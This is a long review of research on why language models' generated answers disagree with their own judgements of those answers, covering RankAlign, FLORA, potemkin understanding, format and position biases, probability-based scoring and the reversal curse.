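The correlation between the two numbers, computed over many pairs of questions and candidate answers, is 100 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. On a task about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B was 76.4. Much of that arises because both numbers tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The correlation was 54.8 among the right answers alone and 45.1 among the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, where all the candidates were right, it was 19.4. So for trivia, how easily the model produces a correct answer is a poor guide to how firmly it accepts that answer.

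RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question–candidate pairs, w and l, where the generator gives w's candidate a clearly higher probability, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is small when the model is much more likely to say "Yes" to w than to l, so training pushes the validator to rank candidates in the generator's order.

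The method raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, but it sometimes made other results much worse. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's results before and after. The last two columns measure how high the generator ranks the right answers. The score would be 100 if they always came first and 50 if they always came second.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Rank score before | Rank score after |
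| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | 76.4 | 94.2 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Word substitution | 58.4 | 76.6 | 17.9 | below 1 |
| Next word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as mild. That is fair for categories, and the paper reports little damage to the generator on trivia and next-word prediction for two Llama models of about the same size. It is hard to accept for Gemma on trivia. Gemma's generator and validator agreed more after the change, but both became less reliable, and the validator accepted only 39.8% of right answers, down from 63.7%.

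One comparison method shows the always-yes problem. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on correct answers and on validator prompts whose answer was always "Yes". The model's acceptance of correct trivia answers rose from 63.7% to 99.9%, while the correlation fell from 19.4 to 18.4. A researcher who counted only acceptances would have thought the gap had closed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also did the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's ranking, but this closed the gap less well. They suspect that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the model is right, because generating an answer is more like what the model does in pre-training.

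### When several answers are right

Gemma's low probability for "mammal" is not necessarily a sign of doubt. Most people would complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog", even though they don't doubt that poodles are mammals. Three of the four people who wrote the RankAlign paper later concluded that we shouldn't expect the two scores to correlate directly. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out what relation should hold instead.

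The request "name a prime below 10" has four right answers (2, 3, 5 and 7). A validator can accept all four with near certainty, but the generator's probabilities for them cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one must have a probability of 25% or less. Some may have much less because people tend to name certain numbers more often than others.

The solution is to measure how readily the model names each number, whether or not the number is correct. One way is to also ask for a wrong answer, with the prompt "name a number below 10 that is not prime". The figures here are invented.

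| Candidate | Probability when asked for a prime | Probability when asked for a non-prime | Ratio | Implied probability of "yes, it is prime" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 45% | 0.5% | 90 | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.1% | 80 | 99% |
| 9 | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |

The model rarely names 2 when asked for a prime, so the raw probability of 2 is much closer to that of 9 than to that of 7. But the model names 2 even more rarely when asked for a non-prime, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is similar for 2 and 7 and far lower for 9.

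The last column follows from a theorem about an idealised agent. The agent is uncertain which answers are right, but never gives one that it takes to be wrong, and when asked for a wrong answer never gives one that it takes to be right. Let p_V be the probability that it considers y right. The probability p_G that it produces y is then p_V multiplied by a, its average tendency to say y when it considers y right. When asked for a wrong answer, it produces y with probability p_G′, which is (1 − p_V) multiplied by b, its average tendency to offer y when it considers y wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

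p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r, where r = b / a

Nobody can measure r directly, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as 1, on the assumption that common answers are equally common whether the agent offers them as right or as wrong. The corrected generator score is then

s = log p_G − log p_G′

The assumption is doubtful for many questions. If an agent thought helium was a wrong answer to "name a noble gas", it would have countless other wrong answers to choose from, so b would be far smaller than a. The paper only compares candidates for the same prompt, so an error in r doesn't change their order if r is off by the same factor for every candidate. The order could change if that factor differs between candidates.

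A second version of the correction subtracts the candidate's log-probability when no question precedes it. This version takes less compute and does not require the model to give wrong answers on request, a skill developers have little reason to train.

The corrections can be applied to an existing model without changing it. The researchers tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. They measured how well each score separates right from wrong candidates by AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen right candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50. For Gemma-2-9b-it, the raw generator score had an AUROC of 57.5 and the validator score had 78.4. The second correction raised the generator's AUROC to about 80. So almost the whole apparent gap on this task came from using raw probability to measure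 what the model took to be correct, as the test-artefact view would predict.

On two other tasks the correction closed only part of the gap. For naming members of a category, it raised the generator's AUROC from 66.9 to 81.2, while the validator's was 94.9. For Python exercises with the larger Gemma-4-31b-it, it raised the generator's AUROC from 65.7 to 72.9, while the validator's was 90.8. The correlation between generator and validator also improved in most cases. On the Python exercises, however, it fell from 34.1 to 22.4 with the second correction, despite the claim in the paper's text that both corrections help on every task.

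The training method, FLORA, uses the corrected score in a loss similar to RankAlign's but reverses the direction, so that the generator learns to rank candidates as the validator does. It also trains on labelled right and wrong answers. FLORA beat the next-best method by 27 points of correlation on both the Python exercises (76.3, against 49.0 for consistency fine-tuning) and IFEval (62.8, against 35.5 for the untrained model). RankAlign remained slightly ahead on categories. Without the correction, FLORA's correlation on the Python exercises was 60.2 instead of 76.3.

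These gains did not come with the loss of validator accuracy seen with RankAlign. On the Python exercises, the validator's accuracy rose from 71.4% to as much as 88.3%, and on categories it fell by at most two or three points, which is within the margin of error. However, the paper tests how well a model ranks fixed sets of candidates, so it does not show that the answers users receive get better.

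### Producing an example and then classifying it

Tests of concepts avoid the problem of competing answers in a different way. A request for a haiku has endless good answers, but the test checks only whether the model classifies the poem it wrote as a haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test as part of a larger study. The paper says a model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of legend, if it passes questions that a person could pass only by understanding a concept but then misapplies the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly answered that its lines did not rhyme.

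The researchers wanted to know whether such failures come from a consistent but mistaken notion of the concept or from conflicting notions. They asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, 2,880 examples in all. In separate queries, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example of the concept. Half of the requests were for false examples, so a model that always said yes would be wrong half the time.

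The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means no mismatches and 1 means as many as guessing would produce. The paper's text reports scores from 0.02 to 0.64, but the lowest overall score in its table is 0.03.

| Model | Incoherence score | Share of own examples misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% |
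| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |

"Misclassified" here means the verdict did not fit the request, not that the verdict was wrong. In game theory, Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

The scores alone cannot establish Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. When GPT-4o writes lines that don't rhyme and then classifies them as non-rhyming, its classification is correct and matches its explanation of the rhyme scheme. It has one representation of rhyme but failed to apply it, perhaps because it had to choose each word before the endings of later lines were settled. A mismatch points to conflicting representations only if the model rejected a correct example, or accepted an incorrect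 one as what the researcher had asked for. Telling these cases apart would require checking the examples themselves.

A second test in the same paper gives a very different ranking. Models wrote new questions about concepts from a general knowledge benchmark, answered them, and then graded both their answers and versions to which they had deliberately added a subtle error. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Gemini-2.0 scored 0.86, Llama-3.3 0.82, GPT-4o 0.46 and Claude-3.5 0.36. Gemini-2.0 was among the most coherent models with examples of concepts but the least coherent when grading answers, while Claude-3.5 went from second-worst to best. Self-rejection seems to depend heavily on what the model has to produce and judge, rather than being a stable trait of the model.

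*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that doubling the error rate seems like a way to inflate the numbers. Doubling is a legitimate correction for guessing when half of the cases are true and half are false, but a reader who takes 0.64 to mean that GPT-4o rejected 64% of its examples will overestimate the problem by a factor of two. The post also denies that people who can define a concept can always apply it. This counts against the paper's comparison with humans, but not against the incoherence test, which only compares a model with itself. The post calls that test interesting and asks whether incoherence falls as models get larger or reason step by step. The table offers only a hint about reasoning, since the two lowest scores belong to models trained to reason before they answer, but o1-mini, another reasoning model,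 did worse than Gemini-2.0, which is not one.

A model may also repeat a textbook example and then recognise it as one, which would test memory. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test designed to rule this out. The model must produce a short example that clearly fits the concept but is not a standard one, then judge whether that example is valid.

### Why producing is sometimes ahead and sometimes behind

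West, Lu and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models can become better at producing something than at understanding it. They found that models could outperform people at generating text and images but did worse than people on tests of understanding. This seems to contradict the FLORA results, where the validator told right answers from wrong ones better than the generator did.

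The findings conflict partly because West and colleagues compare models with people, while the FLORA paper compares a model's writing with its own judging. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of writing tasks and judges 80% of finished texts correctly, while people score 50% and 95%. The model writes better than people and judges worse than they do, but it still judges better than it writes. The FLORA paper also deliberately chose tasks where the validator was stronger, so its results don't show how common such tasks are.

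The rest of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Li and colleagues tested Alpaca-30B as both generator and validator before any consistency training, and which role scored higher depended on the task. In plan arithmetic, the model found a working change only 44.1% of the time but judged proposed changes correctly 97.0% of the time. Finding the right change requires searching through possibilities, while checking one takes a single calculation. In style transfer, the generator scored 89.2% and the validator 75.4%. The generator needed to produce only one rewrite that worked, while the validator had to compare two sentences on a matter of taste. The scores are not strictly comparable because they are not corrected for guessing.

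Guessing can even change which task looks easier. In another part of their study, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models classify examples from outside sources and write new examples under set constraints. For concepts the models had defined correctly, they got about 28% of the classifications wrong and failed 40% of the writing tasks, so classification looks easier. Correcting for guessing doubles the classification failure rate to 55%, which makes writing look easier. The corrected rate is a better guide to what the models know, while the uncorrected rate is a better guide to how often a user would get a wrong classification.

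Even on the corrected scale, which task the model fails more often depends on the subject. GPT-4o had a failure rate of 0.62 when it classified psychological biases in Reddit posts, but only 0.18 when it wrote examples of them. In game theory, the rates were 0.49 for classifying and 0.78 for writing. These rates are rough because they rest on about ten writing tasks per subject, but the reversal makes sense. It is easy to make up a person who keeps spending money on a failing project, but hard to tell from a stranger's post whether they are being cynical. Three psychologists settled such questions by majority vote. A payoff table for a game is hard to write because every number has to fit with the others, but anyone who knows the definition can check the finished table line by line.

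## How much of the disagreement the question format creates

Before researchers can attribute a disagreement to the format, they need to know how often a model gives different answers to an identical prompt.

### The same prompt ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management papers was true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical words, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what the original paper had found. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

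| Share of hypotheses | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The paper reports a consistency of 80.2% for 2024 and 86.8% for 2025. Each figure equals the sum of the first two rows, so it is the share of hypotheses that got the same answer all ten times. The abstract calls the consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer. But in 2025 the model gave the wrong answer all ten times for about half of those hypotheses, so its answers to them were consistent.

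Format comparisons usually compare one answer from each format, so the baseline should be how often two answers to the same prompt differ. Two answers picked at random from ten will differ 20% of the time if nine of the ten agree, and 56% of the time if the ten split evenly. For GPT-5 mini, the rate was roughly 3 to 7%. If its answers in two formats differed on 5% of these hypotheses, there might be no format effect to explain, but if they differed on 30%, most of the disagreement would need a cause other than the variation between answers to the same prompt.

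The baseline has to come from the same model and the same questions, and it matters most for small tests. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, DeepSeek scored 71.4%, 85.7% and 76.2% on three runs of the same quiz questions. If the second run had used a different format, the 14-point rise from the first run would have looked like a format effect.

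Stable answers can also be biased. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall, but it correctly rejected only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the papers had not supported (GPT-3.5 rejected 13.6%). Even if it accepted every supported hypothesis, its balanced accuracy would be only 58%. These figures imply that the papers supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much. Cicek and colleagues report a chance-adjusted accuracy of 60%, but their adjustment assumes that a guesser would be right half the time, which overstates the model's performance here. However, a study that fails to support a hypothesis hasn't shown that it is false, so some of the "true" answers marked wrong may have been correct.

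### Letters and positions

In a multiple-choice question, a model may favour a particular letter or place in the list. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. In each pair, one sentence follows the rules of standard Ukrainian and the other breaks one. The prompt labelled the sentences A and B and asked which was correct. The researchers asked every question twice, once with the sentences in each order.

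Ten of the 19 models picked the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of the pairs. In nearly all the other pairs they picked the same letter twice, so their replies depended almost entirely on position. One of the ten had 12 billion parameters. A model a third of that size, but trained to follow instructions, answered by content two times out of three.

The control is to average over both orders. For each order, let the margin m be the log-probability of the letter for the correct sentence minus that of the letter for the incorrect one. Suppose the model leans towards the correct sentence by an amount d and towards the letter A by an amount b. Then

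m = d + b when the correct sentence is A

m = d − b when the correct sentence is B

and the average is d. If b is larger than d, the model replies "A" both times, but the average still shows which sentence it leaned towards.

Babarytskyi and colleagues score the models by this average, yet they argue that if a model answers by position, its score measures only that preference. This seems too strict, because a constant preference cancels out. One model had the third-highest accuracy in the study although it picked the same sentence in both orders for fewer than one pair in five. We would expect this from a model that slightly prefers the right sentence and strongly prefers one of the letters. Their caution makes sense if the preference for a letter varies with the order of the sentences, because averaging would then not remove all of it, and the remainder could outweigh a small d. *Language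 Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also asks each question in both orders to remove this bias.

Position matters less when the model knows the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, made D the right answer to every question and then swapped the first two options. GPT-4's accuracy changed by no more than about three points on any of four sets of questions. But when it got a medical question wrong, it chose the first of the three wrong options 44% of the time before the swap and 61% after. Without a preference, it would have chosen each about a third of the time.

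### Choosing the least bad option

A multiple-choice question implies that one of the options is right. A model can therefore answer it by ranking the options, without judging whether any of them is true.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions with the options in every possible order. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right in all orders, which removes position effects and nearly all lucky guesses. They then turned each option into a separate yes/no question. The table shows the results for questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

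| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Balanced accuracy | Picks "none of the above" when it is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | 61.4% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 68.5% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 69.5% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 23.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 43.6% |
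| ChatGPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 84.1% | 60.3% |

GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options, even though it had picked the right option every time it saw all four together. If its four verdicts on a question were independent, it would get all four right for only about 37% of these questions. Mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share is likely higher.

A tendency to say yes could explain the first three columns of figures but not the last. For that column, the researchers kept the multiple-choice format and replaced the right option with "none of the above". Five of the seven models chose it less than 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The models may have avoided the phrase itself, so the researchers also tried replacing the right option with meaningless text and telling the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply in 59.5% of cases, almost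 the same rate as with "none of the above". In the rest, it chose a wrong option.

Wang and colleagues also took questions the models had got wrong and asked the models to select every option they considered correct. GPT-4o selected the right answer in 89.9% of cases and its earlier wrong answer in 90.8%, so it seems to have rarely ruled out the right answer. But a model that selected every option would score 100% on both measures, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that GPT-4o was undecided between just two options.

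These models are now about two years old, but the control applies to any model. To find out whether a model considers the Boardwalk the only right answer, a researcher also has to ask about the other three clubs.

### A tendency to say yes

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times whether each was grammatically correct. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 had the strongest bias toward yes, giving that answer 89.1% of the time. Its reported accuracy of 55.6% implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones.

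Repeating the question does not remove this bias. When Dentella and colleagues counted only a model's more common answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85.0%, because random variation had been hiding some of the bias.

Changing the prompt helped more. People in the same study had to press C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, while the models could reply freely. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) gave the models the same instructions as the people, and the yes bias disappeared in all but the oldest of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than the human participants. But text-davinci-003 remained close to chance even without the bias, so the bias alone did not explain its inaccurate answers.

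Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to how Hu and colleagues coded some of the replies. In one case, a model repeated a sentence about meeting John and Karen and added a "C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct judgement. The objection is fair, but we can't tell from one odd reply how much the coding changed the results.

Another control is to compare yes/no answers to two matched sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, counts a model as correct if it leans towards "Yes" more strongly for the good sentence than for the bad one:

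log P(Yes | good) − log P(No | good) > log P(Yes | bad) − log P(No | bad)

A fixed preference for "Yes" adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't affect the result. The comparison measures whether the model can tell the sentences apart, but a user who sees only the model's replies might still get "Yes" for both.

The bias towards "yes" seems to be weakening in newer models. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, they leaned less towards "yes" and scored lower as a result, because "yes" was the right answer to a disproportionate number of questions. But GPT-5 mini's results on unsupported hypotheses suggest the bias has not gone away.

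### Several wordings and first tokens

A model can also split its probability among several wordings of one answer. Suppose it gives "the Boardwalk" 18%, "Boardwalk" 12%, "the Boardwalk club" 6% and "the Haçienda" 20%. A researcher who compares only "the Boardwalk" with "the Haçienda" will conclude that the model prefers the Haçienda, although the Boardwalk has 36% in total.

The same problem affects the scoring of written answers. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests with twelve versions of each prompt. They ranked the models by accuracy for each version, then measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the agreement was 0.59 when a program counted the words that an answer shared with the answer key. It rose to 0.87 when a language model with the key in its prompt judged whether the answer meant the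 same thing as the key. On a mathematics test, where the program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, both methods gave 0.96. So researchers don't need a language model as judge if the program treats equivalent answers alike.

Some tests take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of having it write one. This goes wrong if the model would have started its reply with something other than an option, such as "The correct answer is". On a set of school science questions with four options, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25%, which is no better than guessing, to 90% under this method, depending on the prompt. When the judge read the model's written answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the model was writing the right answer about nine times out of ten even with the worst prompt.

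### Asking about grammar or measuring it

In these examples it is fairly clear which score is at fault, but it is less clear when a model's probabilities disagree with its answers to direct questions. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy argue for trusting the probabilities. One of their experiments used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They compared the probabilities that models gave the two final words, then asked the same models which word was more likely to come next. In other experiments they used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked either which sentence was better English or whether a single sentence was good.

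The probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Answers agreed less with the probabilities as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. Models also did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed only one. This makes part of the comparison unfair, because the probability method always compares two sentences. But the probabilities generally did at least as well as the prompted answers even when the prompt showed both.

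Hu and colleagues applied this method to the sentences on which Dentella and colleagues had found the models close to chance. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test and checked to which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100%, except on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where people also did poorly (47.1%). The difference in probability also predicted how many people accepted a sentence.

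Leivada and colleagues replied that this replaces a judgement about one sentence with a comparison of two. They argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. The same models had scored 59% and 56% when Dentella and colleagues asked them directly.

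The probability threshold is a poor test of grammar. A long sentence full of rare words is improbable even if its grammar is perfect, and a short sentence with a mistake can be far more probable. Only matched pairs hold length and vocabulary nearly constant, so Hu and colleagues have the better evidence on whether these models had learned the rules. But a user who asks whether one sentence is grammatical gets the model's written reply, and these replies were unreliable.

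Probabilities can also mislead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that a difference in probability may reflect how likely a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical. In standard Ukrainian, for example, a name changes form when it is used to address someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models in the Ukrainian study gave the correct form a higher probability than the unchanged name in only 15.3% of cases. The correct form is about half a token longer on average, and every extra token lowers the total probability. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the accuracy to 32.3%, but lowered it for all five other kinds of grammar in the study. A model with further training on Ukrainian text reached 95% with the same correction, so the other models' remaining errors probably come from their training text.

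Results from 2026 also weaken the general case for using probabilities to test models. Pasternak tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on where to put the emphasis in a sentence. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All the models did better than chance when scored by probability, and the small ones did worse when asked directly, as in Hu and Levy's experiments. But several of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences than when scored by probability.

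Pasternak proposes that models rarely emphasise words unless asked, which lowers the probability of both sentences and makes the comparison less reliable. To test this, he replaced capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols around the emphasised word, which a model is even less likely to write. Probabilities and direct questions both gave worse results, but the probabilities worsened proportionally more. He suggests that the two methods may measure equally real abilities, like producing and understanding speech. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the two methods often gave different results and that neither was consistently better. So these results give proponents of the test-artefact view no general reason to trust the probabilities over the replies.

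### What better scoring leaves

Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, covering 50 questions per test under all twelve prompts. The last column of the table shows how often a question got the same grade, right or wrong, under every prompt. The other two columns show how well the model rankings agreed.

| Test | Ranking agreement, mechanical scoring | Ranking agreement, scoring by meaning | Same grade under all twelve prompts |
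| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Across all six tests, the answers to 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once. The researchers always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these changes. Average accuracy barely reflects them because the gains and losses mostly cancel out.

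Twelve prompts give a question many chances to change, however. The paper also reports an agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.81 for all the tests together. It is defined as

κ = 1 − D/E

where D is how often two prompts lead to different grades and E is how often they would do so by chance. With only two possible grades, E can't be more than 50%, so D was at most about 9%. That is not far above the 3 to 7% for GPT-5 mini with identical prompts, although the models and questions differ. Hua and colleagues conclude that the wording of a prompt has minimal impact on whether the answer is correct. This is reasonable for ARC-Challenge and SimpleQA, but hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where almost half of the questions changed.

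Larger changes of format leave more disagreement. Li, Li and colleagues put 100 questions about pregnancy and infant care to three models as multiple choice and in free text, and had people grade the free-text answers. All three models did better on multiple choice. For GPT-4, the correlation between getting a question right in one format and in the other was only 0.39. Guessing must account for some of the mismatch. GPT-4 got about 64% of the multiple-choice questions right, which it would do if it knew about 52% of the answers and guessed the rest. If it also got exactly that 52% right in free text, the correlation would be about 0.78. The study didn't measure how much the answers varied with identical prompts, so random variation could explain part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.39.

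Pasternak's experiment controls for more of the possible faults. It uses the same sentences in both formats, and its scoring cancels any fixed preference for a letter or for "yes". The models, especially larger ones, still generally did better when choosing between two sentences than when judging each one separately. Pasternak allows that better prompts might improve the yes/no results, but the comparison itself probably helps too, because seeing the sentences side by side shows the model what it has to judge.

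The test-artefact view therefore explains differences between wordings of a question better than differences between formats. Correcting the generator scores also closed nearly the whole gap on one task but only part of it on others. Scoring alone can't easily explain why GPT-4o accepted wrong options, since it had picked the right one whatever order the options were in. The unequal-access view could explain this, because a weak association might be enough to rank the right option first but not to reject the others.

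## Why models fail to recall a fact in reverse

Faults in the test explain very little of the reversal curse. A model that has learned a fact in one direction can score close to zero in the other, even on questions with a single right answer. The standard experiment comes from *The Reversal Curse*. It tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first Llama models, so its results are now dated, but researchers still use its design and data.

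### Invented celebrities and real parents

The researchers had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne and the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and paired them at random. They divided the facts into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description. In the second, the description came first. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the pattern that such facts can be turned round. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on all of this, the researchers tested it on the first two groups with wordings that it had not seen. The largest GPT-3 gave these results:

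| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the other direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to achieve with a description than with a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak association, so the researchers also gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of the twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. This is evidence against the unequal-access view, because a fact that is stored but hard to reach should make the right name at least slightly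 more probable. With only 30 facts per run, though, the test could have missed a very small difference.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by varying the training settings, repeating the experiment with a Llama model, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. The third group of facts, which appeared in both orders, did not help the models reverse the others. The researchers also replaced the facts with instructions. Llama models that had read instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time. When the form was "Answer with this when you see this question", they succeeded less than 7% of the time, which is probably chance.

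The models did not assign a higher probability to the reversed sentence after training on the original. The researchers argue that a model that had learned how people write should have done so, because people often write a fact in both orders, sometimes in the same document. This is their reply to the objection that a language model predicts what people write, and so might infer the reversed fact without stating it.

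A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. The researchers asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases (a caption in the paper gives 28%). For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. A single correct response out of ten was enough to count as a success.

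The 79% and the 33% come from different sets of questions. For the 33%, the researchers kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent, so on those pairs it scored 100% in one direction and 33% in the other. Selecting the pairs this way also exaggerates the gap. A balanced test would have added pairs for which GPT-4 could name the famous child when given the parent, and then asked it to name the parent when given the child.

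GPT-4 might also have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Another reason the researchers call the result tentative is that they could not see GPT-4's training data. Many web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few are about her.

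### One direction or both

If any current commercial model can answer both "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", it may be only because its training data contained the fact in both orders. Well-known facts are likely to appear in both orders, so users will mostly notice the failure with obscure facts.

Newer models still have trouble reversing facts they have met in only one direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports results for LLaMA-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-3.5 4B, each fine-tuned on facts in one order. The three models scored between 0 and 15.9% on reversed questions. Qwen-3.5, the newest, scored 81 to 100% in the trained direction and 0 to 3% in the other.

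The paper describes Qwen-3.5 as a reasoning-oriented model and concludes that such models do not automatically avoid the problem. However, the test limited every answer to 32 tokens, too few to go through possible names and check each one. The models are also small, and the parent–child part of the test used real celebrities, so LLaMA-3.1 may have learned some of the "reversed" answers in its original training.

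Training methods other than fine-tuning also have this effect. *The Reversal Curse* cites two other studies from 2023 with similar results. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic text and found that the models completely failed to recall facts in reverse. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model had to produce B after A, texts in which A came before B had far more influence than texts with the opposite order.

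### Why training works in one direction

A language model learns to predict each word only from the words before it. Training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" therefore adjusts the weights to make "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but never requires the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob".

The adjustment only improves the prediction the model has just made, which started from Alice. It does not also change how the model represents Bob in a way that would lead from a later question about him to Alice.

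One can trace this exactly in a very simple model whose weights form a table, with a column for each word it can read and a row for each word it can predict. Every entry starts at zero. Training on "Alice" followed by "Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row, and lowers the others in Alice's column. Bob's column doesn't change, so when the model later reads "Bob", it gives every word the same probability. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for a one-layer model. The forward probability approaches 100%, while the reverse probability never rises above that of a random guess.

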